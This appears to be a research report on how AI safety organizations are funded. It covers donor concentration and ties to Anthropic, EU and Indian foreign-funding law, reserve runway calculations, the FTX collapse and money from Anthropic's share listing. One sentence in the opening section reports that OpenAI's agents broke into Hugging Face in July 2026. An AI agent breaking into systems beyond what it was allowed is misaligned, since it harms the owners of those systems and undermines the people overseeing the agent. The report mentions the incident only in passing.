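Giving away shares doesn't remove personal ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. (Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient.) Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer estimated at $37.8 billion based on the company's February 2026 valuation. Coefficient is "a favorite of Anthropic executives", according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion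 philanthropy boom*. It could receive a large part of that money even if it never owned another share.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that his organization belongs to one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview quoted in The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The $36m grant went to Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood's work shows that Coefficient's money can pay for close scrutiny of an AI company. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so a better test of independence would be whether Coefficient's grantees examine Anthropic just as closely.

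Groups can reduce suspicion by refusing money connected to AI companies, as Astralis does, but few small groups could afford to turn down both of SFF's donors. It is easier for them to disclose who funds them. Without a full list of SaferAI's funders, for example, readers of its ratings can't check how many funders own shares in the companies it rates.

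## Laws and scrutiny aimed at foreign funding

In October 2025 the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that American sources provide a third of the funding for Brussels' most influential think tanks. Journalists and officials studying foreign money in Brussels have mostly looked at technology companies and large foundations, and have paid little attention to AI safety donors. India is much stricter than the EU and decides which organizations may accept foreign grants.

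### American money in Brussels

Follow the Money's *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking* describes donors ranging from philanthropists to major technology firms. The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for transparent lobbying, reports that the investigation found at least €115 million of American money out of a total of about €350 million. Google, Microsoft and Meta gave more than €7 million in 2023, which would be about 6% of the American money if both figures cover the same year.

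The total depends heavily on which organizations count as Brussels think tanks. The Brookings Institution, the Atlantic Council and the World Resources Institute are among those counted with the most American money, but all three are based in Washington. A donation that the Atlantic Council spends in Washington therefore seems to count as American money in Brussels.

In *Think tanks in Brussels*, a study for the French government's planning commission, Blum (2026) argues that wholly American organizations account for much of the €115 million. He excluded them and examined 21 think tanks that work mainly on European policy and have budgets above €500,000. He could confirm about €4 million of American funding for 2024, at least four times the French total. Google alone gave about €1 million. The four largest budgets he mentions add up to €25.7 million, so the confirmed American money is less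 than 16% of the sample's total income. The true share could be higher, because many think tanks name their donors without publishing the amounts.

Neither investigation gives a separate figure for AI. Blum's sample includes the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which he describes as depending mainly on two Dutch foundations. He ranks it 16th for diversity of funding, with a score of 0.017 out of 1. Bruegel, an economics think tank with 60 funders of five types, scores 1.

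Blum's score averages one mark for the number of funders and another for the number of funder types, such as companies, foundations and governments. CFG gets almost nothing for its three funders and zero for having only one type. One small government grant would raise its score to about 0.15, even if the two Dutch foundations still paid for nearly everything. The score ignores the funders' nationality. It's a reasonable warning that CFG has few funders, but it doesn't measure how much CFG would lose if one of them left.

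No one seems to have published a similar investigation of AI safety funding in Paris or Berlin, so groups there have faced few specific accusations. The sharpest European criticism of an AI safety organization's funding is still the European AI & Society Fund's complaint about the Future of Life Institute. CFG has answered general questions about its funding in advance by publishing its funding principles.

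AI safety groups could still suffer from general suspicion of American money. Technology companies often want weaker rules than AI safety donors do, but a politician who objects to American influence on the AI Act may not distinguish between them. The State Department may add to the suspicion. It plans to fund European think tanks and charities that share the Trump administration's views, according to The Brussels Times' *US to bankroll far-right think tanks in Europe against digital laws*. Blum wants France to discuss new rules on funding from certain public and private actors outside Europe, and such rules could eventually affect philanthropists too.

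### The EU's Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is a public list of organizations that try to influence EU policy. Commissioners and senior officials generally meet only organizations on the list, so a policy group in Brussels has little choice but to join. According to Blum, about 700 think tanks are on it, around 100 of them based in Brussels.

A nonprofit on the register has to publish its budget, its main types of funding, and the name of any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget. The six-person group in the worked example spends €550,000 a year, so it would have to name a donor who gave €60,000 but not one who gave €50,000. Eleven Americans giving €50,000 each could fund the whole group without being named. AI safety groups rarely have that many donors, so the rule probably reveals more about them than about a think tank like Bruegel.

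The register may not name the original donor. If Coefficient pays a grant through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the recipient may list only the community foundation. A donor's address can also be misleading. Blum points out that the European Climate Foundation relies heavily on American foundations, so a grant from it looks more European than it is.

### The proposed EU directive

In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying on behalf of governments outside the EU. According to the European Parliament's *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*, each member state would keep a register, and an organization would have to join it by the time it started lobbying. The organization would report which country it was working for and how much it received each year. The public would see the yearly amounts, the countries and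 the main goals.

An ordinary philanthropic grant almost certainly wouldn't count, because Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient aren't governments and general support isn't payment for lobbying on someone's behalf. According to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation*, the Parliament's version also excludes research, normal civil society work and general foreign funding.

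Money from governments outside the EU, which now include Britain's, needs more care. SaferAI's review for the British government was research, not lobbying. If Britain paid SaferAI to persuade members of the European Parliament to adopt British testing standards, SaferAI would probably have to register. A think tank paid by the US State Department to lobby against the AI Act would probably have to register too.

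The directive is still a proposal. The European Parliament approved its position on 27 November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions, according to its *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its position on transparency of interest representation* noted that the EU's national governments, which must also agree to the text, had no common position at the time. In June 2026 the tracking service BILL's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* listed the proposal as under negotiation, with no activity since 19 December 2025. If the two sides agree, each country will still have to write the rules into its own law.

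The Commission wants common rules across the EU and argues that covert foreign interference threatens democracy, especially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In its public consultation, 84.5% of respondents thought paid lobbying for foreign governments carried a high risk of such interference, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentage is weak evidence of general public opinion.

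Critics accept the aim of exposing covert lobbying but object to vague terms such as "third-country sponsor". The Balkan network fears that some governments will write national laws that use this vagueness against groups they dislike. It adds that authorities in the Western Balkans and Turkey have already used transparency rules to stigmatize nonprofits, and could now claim the EU's approval. The danger for an AI safety group is a national law that treats an American foundation as an arm of the American government. That seems unlikely in Berlin, but groups under more hostile governments have more reason to read the national version closely.

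### How India controls foreign grants

India has restricted foreign donations since 1976. The current law is the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) of 2010, which the Home Ministry administers. A group in Bengaluru that wants an American grant must take the following steps, most of which appear in *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

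1. **Get approval.** A group that has operated for at least three years can apply for registration, which lasts five years. A younger group can ask for "prior permission" to receive a particular grant for a particular project.
2. **Choose a purpose.** Since 22 June 2026, an applicant for registration has had to pick its purposes from a list of 105 and name the states where it will work, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*. Changing either requires another application.
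3. **Use the designated account.** All foreign donations must first arrive in an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. The group can then move the money to its other accounts.
4. **Spend the money itself.** Since 2020, recipients haven't been able to pass foreign donations on to other organizations. They must also spend the money on activities in India.
5. **Limit administration.** At most 20% of each year's foreign donations can go to administrative costs. The limit was 50% until 2020.
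6. **Report every year.** The group files audited accounts that name its donors. Under the new rules, it also has to identify the ultimate donors behind donor-advised funds and other intermediaries, and list its publications and social media accounts.

The government can cancel a group's registration if it breaks the Act or makes a false statement, or if officials think cancellation is in the public interest. It can also cancel if the group does nothing useful in its field for two years. The 2026 rules define useful activity as spending at least 1 million rupees (about $11,000 at the exchange rate used earlier) of foreign money in two financial years. A small group that relies mainly on Indian donations could lose its registration for using too little foreign money.

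India had 14,449 active registrations in mid-2026, 28% of the total, along with 22,498 cancelled and 15,212 expired ones, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*. Some registrations expire because the group stops seeking foreign money, so expiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

### An American grant in Bengaluru

Suppose an American foundation offers $300,000 (27 million rupees) over three years to an AI policy group in Bengaluru. The group is less than three years old, so it needs the government's prior permission to accept the grant. AZB & Partners' *FCRA Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) explains that the government may release grants above 10 million rupees in instalments. The group then gets each further instalment only after it proves that it has spent 75% of the previous one and officials have verified this.

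If the group receives $100,000 at a time and spends it evenly over a year, it can ask for more after nine months, when it has three months of cash left. If the checks take five months, it will be about $17,000 short, even though the American foundation has already agreed to pay.

The limit on administration causes another shortfall. In the worked example, a third of the Bengaluru group's budget, or $100,000, is overhead. If all of it counts as administration, the grant can cover only $60,000, and the group would have to raise the other $40,000 in India. If it used the American money anyway, the fine would be 5% of the excess or 100,000 rupees, whichever is higher, according to Business Today (2026). Here the fine would be 180,000 rupees, or $2,000. For a registered group, the bigger threat is having its registration cancelled. Pay for researchers who carry out the project generally doesn't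 count as administration, so whether a group stays within the limit can depend on how it describes each job in its accounts.

AI policy work may also be a poor fit for the Act's listed purposes, which are religious, cultural, economic, educational and social. AZB & Partners warn that groups whose work doesn't clearly match a listed purpose may struggle to register. A laboratory or fellowship could probably apply to register on the basis of research or education, as it would under charity law. The Act also bars organizations of a political nature and some news organizations from receiving foreign money. A group that campaigns for limits on AI, or publishes a newsletter about AI news, should get legal advice before it applies.

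The new rules make it harder for an organization to gain credibility by involving well-known people from abroad. It usually can't register or get prior permission if its governing body includes a foreign national who isn't of Indian origin. A well-known researcher from Berkeley could probably still advise the Bengaluru group, as long as she had no control over its management.

The group has several lawful options:

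| Route | How it works | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | The group can accept money from different foreign donors for five years | It needs three years of activity and a listed purpose |
| Prior permission | The group accepts one approved grant for one project | It has to apply again for the next grant |
| Approved host | A university or nonprofit that may receive foreign money employs the researchers | The host controls the project and can't pass the grant on |
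| Sale of services | A foreign customer buys a report or test | The sale has to be genuine, and Indian tax law may limit a charity's business income |
| Indian donors | The group raises money inside India | Few known donors there pay for this work |

The ban on passing money on prevents an Indian host from acting like an American fiscal sponsor that funds a separate association. An Indian organization can still sell services, because the Act covers donations. *FCRA amendment tightens foreign funding rules for public welfare* (Kulkarni, 2026), which supports the government's changes, also describes the law as applying mainly to donations and "not payments". But officials could treat a payment as a donation if the customer gets no real product. A foreign organization could also hire an Indian researcher directly, though that would enlarge its own team without building an Indian organization.

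### The dispute over India's law

The Indian government says the FCRA is meant to trace foreign money and protect elections, public order and national security. The Press Information Bureau denies that the law is a ban, pointing out that about 16,200 organizations received 230 billion rupees (about $2.6 billion) from abroad in 2024–25. India's ambassador to the United States, quoted in IANS's *India counters myths over FCRA Bill* (2026), argues that the law affects few organizations because only 14,450 of India's more than three million nonprofits are registered under it. The 14,450 figure leaves out groups that wanted foreign money but couldn't get approval or decided not to try.

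The government also compares the FCRA with laws in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The comparison is weak because those laws mainly make people disclose work they do for foreign governments or other foreign clients. They don't require a charity to get permission before accepting a research grant.

Amnesty International's *Parliament must reject proposal to extend restrictions on overseas funding for NGOs* (2026) accuses the authorities of using the FCRA to "harass, intimidate and censor" human rights groups. PRS, an independent research group in India, doubts that the Home Ministry had the power to add a list of 105 purposes to a law that mentions only five broad categories. If a court agreed, AI policy groups might find it easier to register.

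The authorities can already take over whatever a group bought with foreign money if the government cancels the group's registration or the group surrenders it. A bill introduced in March 2026 would extend this to registrations that expire, and would let the authorities keep the property permanently if the group doesn't regain its registration in time.

Suppose the Bengaluru group later registers and buys a $40,000 server, half with American money and half with Indian money. If its registration expires, the authorities take the whole server. The group can ask for the Indian-funded half, but only if it can be separated from the rest, and a server can't usefully be split. PRS notes that switching to Indian donors wouldn't avoid this. To keep the server, the group would have to stay registered, which means spending about $5,600 of foreign money a year. PRS thinks the bill wouldn't apply in the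 same way to property bought under prior permission, so that route may be safer for a group planning a single project.

PRS also objects that a group couldn't appeal under the Act if the government refused to renew its registration. The Press Information Bureau replies that the group could still go to court. Both can be right, because Indian courts can review official decisions even when a law provides no appeal, though a lawsuit could cost a small group more than its server.

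The government postponed debate on the bill in August after opposition parties and civil society groups protested, according to Business Standard's *What is the FCRA Amendment Bill* (2026), and Parliament sent it to a joint committee. Christian organizations have led much of the opposition because they fear losing churches, schools and hospitals. Several Hindu groups and accountants told the committee they support the bill, according to Rediff's *Christian groups from NE oppose FCRA bill, seek its scrapping*. Nair (2026), in *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session*, reports that the government may amend it. Parliament is expected to take up the bill in the winter session, after the committee reports, according to Republic World's *Parliament's Winter Session From December 21 To 30* (2026). The 2026 rules are already in force.

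### Hungary, Australia and Canada

In 2017 Hungary required most nonprofits that received more than 7.2 million forints (roughly €20,000) a year from abroad to register as foreign-supported organizations and to put that label on their websites and publications. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2020, holding that it restricted the free movement of capital and violated rights to privacy and freedom of association. The court accepted that governments may have good reasons to want transparency, but it rejected treating every foreign-funded group as a threat. Hungary repealed the law in 2021.

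That judgment also matters for groups in Paris and Berlin, because the EU's rules on free movement of capital cover money from outside the EU. If Germany made groups label themselves as foreign-funded because of a grant from Coefficient, they could cite the Hungarian case to challenge the requirement. The judgment doesn't protect them from every disclosure rule. In 2023 Hungary passed another law, which set up an office to investigate foreign influence, although the country's change of government in 2026 may have ended that policy.

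Australia's 2018 Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme covers political work for foreign governments and for organizations and people connected to them. Good Ancestors Policy wouldn't have to register just because SFF supports it. Australia separately restricts foreign donations for election spending, so the group would need to be more careful if it used SFF's money to tell people how to vote.

Canada passed a similar law in 2024 but was still setting up its register in July 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. The law is aimed at arrangements with foreign states to influence Canadian politics or government. Mila worked on the International AI Safety Report under a contract with the British state, but its job was to help produce a scientific review. Mila would have more reason to register if Britain also asked it to lobby Canadian ministers to act on the report.

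| Law | Does a private foreign grant trigger it? | Known effect on AI safety groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Transparency Register | No, but groups on the register must name large donors | CFG is on the register |
| Proposed EU directive | Almost certainly not | None, since it isn't in force |
| India's FCRA | Yes | Probably deters some funders |
| Hungary's 2017 law | Yes, above the threshold | None known before its repeal |
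| Australia's scheme | Not by itself | None known |
| Canada's law | Not by itself | None known |

The evidence that the FCRA has affected AI safety groups is indirect. The law may be part of the reason that BlueDot excludes India and that SFF's recent main rounds list no recipients legally based there, though a shortage of applicants could also explain SFF's lists. Needing even one application to the Home Ministry is probably enough reason for a funder to give a $5,000 grant to someone in another country instead.

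## How long the money lasts

A group with nine months of expenses in reserve can last from nine months to more than two years after a funder leaves, depending on how much of its income that funder provided.

### Losing the main funder

The six-person group in the worked example spends €45,833 a month. Suppose it has €412,500 in unrestricted funds, enough to cover nine months of spending. Its income normally equals its spending, and 70% of that income comes from one foundation. The foundation decides not to renew its grant, and payments stop today. A replacement grant takes six months from application to payment, and the group must give staff three months' notice before dismissing them.

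The other 30% of its income keeps arriving, so the group draws €32,083 a month from its reserves. The reserves last 12.9 months (nine months divided by 0.7). To pay everyone through the notice period, the group has to start dismissing people just before the end of the tenth month. If it applies elsewhere on the first day, it hears back after six months. A rejection then leaves less than four months before dismissals begin, which is too short for a second attempt, so the group should apply to several funders at once.

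If the group gives two researchers notice on the first day, it saves €11,458 a month from the fourth month, which extends its reserves to about 18 months. It could then wait for a second round of answers in month 12 before dismissing anyone else. But if the first application succeeds, the group will have lost two researchers it could have kept.

The table compares this group with one that has the same reserves and three equal funders.

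| Who stops paying | Monthly shortfall | Reserves last | Latest date to give notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 70% funder | €32,083 | 12.9 months | Month 9.9 |
| One of three equal funders | €15,278 | 27 months | Month 24 |
| Two of three | €30,556 | 13.5 months | Month 10.5 |
| All three | €45,833 | 9 months | Month 6 |

After losing one of three equal funders, the group has time to make four applications in a row. If all three leave together, it has to give notice on the day the first answer is due, almost four months earlier than the group with one dominant funder would. Three funders are much safer than one only if they are unlikely to leave at the same time.

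The wait can also be longer than six months. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes five months from deadline to decision and runs its main round once a year. A group that just missed the deadline could wait 17 months, longer than its reserves would last without the 70% funder. The post's author, an evaluator in the 2026 round, thinks SFF's evaluators pay too little attention to applicants' runway, partly because the software doesn't highlight it.

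### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund was the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. It had made grants worth around $100 million by November, when FTX collapsed and the fund shut down.

FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, so the others shared a little over $30 million.

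When FTX collapsed, grantees lost future income and feared that the bankruptcy court would make them return money they had already received. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes researchers at leading universities who never got the money they were promised, and others who tried to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

Such a demand would badly shorten the example group's runway. Suppose the 70% funder collapses and the group has to set aside €200,000 of its reserves for possible repayment. The rest lasts 6.6 months, so the group has to give notice after 3.6 months, well before it hears about a replacement grant.

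Open Philanthropy, another large donor, gave $753,162 to help affected individual grantees with their career plans, and supported some organizations separately. It could do so because its main donors had made their money from Facebook, not cryptocurrency.

Nobody seems to have published a list of which FTX grantees outside the Bay Area and London closed, shrank or survived. They may have fared worse than grantees in those hubs, since they probably knew fewer of the remaining funders, but there is no good evidence either way. Groups that had never taken FTX money could also have suffered, because former FTX grantees were now applying to the same funders.

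### Slow decisions in 2026

Even a funder that doesn't collapse can cause trouble by delaying its decisions. Manifund reports that in September 2026 Ethan Ashkie, who heads SFF's operating company, acknowledged that SFF's process had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and "delays in grant decisions". SFF still published its results in September, as its evaluators had expected, so the delays may have affected particular grants more than the whole round. Each extra month's wait costs the example group €32,083.

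SFF's faster Speculation Grants help some applicants. Replying to its critic, SFF said it had approved more than $8 million of them in April and May. A group that gets one may survive the wait during a long funding round, but it can't count on getting one.

Schmidt Sciences has been late too. It planned to decide on two AI safety calls in the summer of 2026, but had announced no winners by 1 November. Lightcone Commons hopes to cut its average decision time to two or three weeks in early 2027.

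### Money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The banks running the sale then bought more shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

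The listing could produce charitable money in three ways. The estimates below use different share prices, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Source | Estimated value | When large gifts could start | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B at $87.64 a share | No timetable | Anthropic has already contributed the shares |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $76B at about $95 a share | Mostly spring 2027 | Anthropic gives one or three shares for each one pledged |
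| Founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112B at $83 a share | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Voluntary and revocable |

Some employees may put their shares in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so a group that needs money by March shouldn't rely on this money.

The money isn't reserved for AI safety either. Anthropic recently committed $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for gifts from employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But at $87.64 a share, even 1% of the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match combined would be worth about $1.4 billion, close to the $1.64 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

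Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. OpenAI may list next year. Some donors are already acting on these expectations. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wants to "spend faster in response to these trends". Grants made in 2026 may therefore be larger than they would be if donors expected AI shares to fall.

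### When several funders lose money together

Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day, fell to $73.85 six days later and hit a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The method behind the estimates that Canelakes reports would value the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match at about $121 billion at the low and $201 billion at the record, eight days later. The difference of about $80 billion is nearly 50 times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

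Several existing funders would also lose money if AI companies became less valuable. Tallinn, Macroscopic, and Moskovitz and Tuna all invested in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Suppose a group in Prague gets a third of its income from each of Coefficient, SFF and Macroscopic. A fall in Anthropic's value could hurt all three funders at once. Adding a donor who works at Anthropic would increase the group's income without reducing this risk.

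Stan usefully warns that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", but donors don't have to cut their grants whenever share prices fall, because they have other assets and can draw on savings in bad years. Technology shares also don't always move together. On 20 November Anthropic's shares fell along with those of large technology and chip companies, but on the next trading day Anthropic's fell again while the Nasdaq index rose about 6%.

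A crash would therefore probably shrink grants, but not make every funder leave at once. If all three funders halved their grants, the example group's reserves would last 18 months, five months longer than if it lost a funder that provided 70% of its money. Replacing the money would be harder, though, because other groups would be looking for grants at the same time. Some donors might also give less because they had decided that dangerous AI was further away.

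Having more funders protects a group well if one foundation changes its mind, but to withstand a crash it needs money from people or institutions that don't depend on AI companies. Research councils, older European foundations and government contracts could provide some. Astralis also helps itself by refusing money from AI companies, though its donors may own technology shares.

### Talos Network's search for €200,000

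Talos Network trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe and arranges paid placements in think tanks, governments and international organizations. Most of its money has come from Coefficient. It planned to spend €2.5 million in 2026 and expected previous donors to provide about 80% of this. It asked new donors for €200,000 as a first step toward the remaining €500,000.

Talos wanted the money mainly because of where it comes from. It says some European institutions can't or won't accept staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor. The €200,000 would pay for ten six-month placements in governments, at €20,000 each. Talos admits it is still testing whether institutions care about the source of funding, though early evidence suggests some do.

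The new money would do much less to protect Talos against the loss of its main funder. €200,000 would cover slightly less than a month of its planned spending. If Coefficient provided the whole 80% and then left, nine months' runway would last just over 11 months, even if Talos had raised the full €500,000 elsewhere. Talos hopes a broader set of donors will help it win larger grants from European foundations, which would give it much more protection.

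Other groups also depend on Talos, whose fellows have worked at SaferAI, the Simon Institute, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. If Talos closed, these groups could lose a source of junior staff. Their own accounts might not show this help as American support.

### Whether groups lack money or people

Some of the surplus has reached groups outside the United States and Britain. SFF more than doubled its recommendations for them in 2026. But Talos Network's hosts told Talos that experienced staff were a major bottleneck in European AI policy. Talos has an interest in saying so, since it was launching a program for people with at least ten years' experience, but the claim is plausible because a policy group can train a graduate in a year but can't quickly give someone the experience of running a team or working in a ministry.

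Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in early 2025 or earlier that his team had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. He also said a lack of grantmakers had limited the team's giving. More recently, grantmaking.ai left dozens of endorsed projects unfunded, so good small projects still lack money.

There are also too few people deciding on grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, each would have to give out an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. A grantmaker with that much to give away has a strong reason to make one $5 million grant to a familiar group in Berkeley rather than fifty $100,000 grants in cities she has never visited.

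More money would probably help a small group in Nairobi immediately, if a funder noticed it. An established policy group in Brussels with several grants may find it harder to hire a good manager than to raise money. Doubling its budget for a year could make it less secure, because it would have to hire quickly and then raise twice as much when the grant came up for renewal.

### What the remedies cost

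The table shows how each remedy would help the example group if it lost the funder that provides 70% of its money. With no remedy, its reserves would last 12.9 months.

| Remedy | What it takes | Reserves last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger reserves | Saving another €137,500 | 17.1 months |
| Multi-year core grant | Persuading the main funder to commit for two more years | 36.9 months |
| Membership fees | 500 members paying €100 a year | 14.8 months |
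| Paid services | €100,000 a year for work that existing staff can do | 17.4 months |
| Merger | Joining an identical group and saving €70,750 a year on operations and bookkeeping | 14.2 months |

Reserves are the most dependable remedy because the group controls the money. But a group that saves 5% of its budget each year needs five years to add three months of runway, and it usually can't save from project grants. The Centre for Future Generations covered its 2025 deficit from reserves, which few small groups could do.

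A multi-year core grant helps most and has almost no downside for the group, but the funder gives up some freedom to change its mind. BlueDot has a three-year grant from Coefficient, and the Centre for Future Generations has five years of seed money. A group can still lose the money if the donor fails, as FTX's grantees learned. The grant is safest if the funder pays early and it doesn't expire in the same month as the group's other grants.

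Membership fees suit campaigns with many supporters better than laboratories or policy groups. None of the groups discussed so far is known to cover a large part of its budget this way. The 500 members in the table would pay only 9% of the example group's costs, even if collecting their fees cost nothing.

SaferAI has shown that governments will pay for risk assessments. But the €100,000 in the table is based on the assumption that existing staff have time to do the work. If the group has to hire someone, the contract may barely extend its runway.

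Timaeus has merged with Resolution. A merger would save the example group little money because it spends most of its budget on researchers. If both partners depend on the same foundation, the merged group will too. A merger might still be worthwhile if one partner has a good manager and the other can't find one.

The example group should probably start by asking its main funder for a longer core grant and putting any spare income into reserves. It can do both before it finds a second funder.
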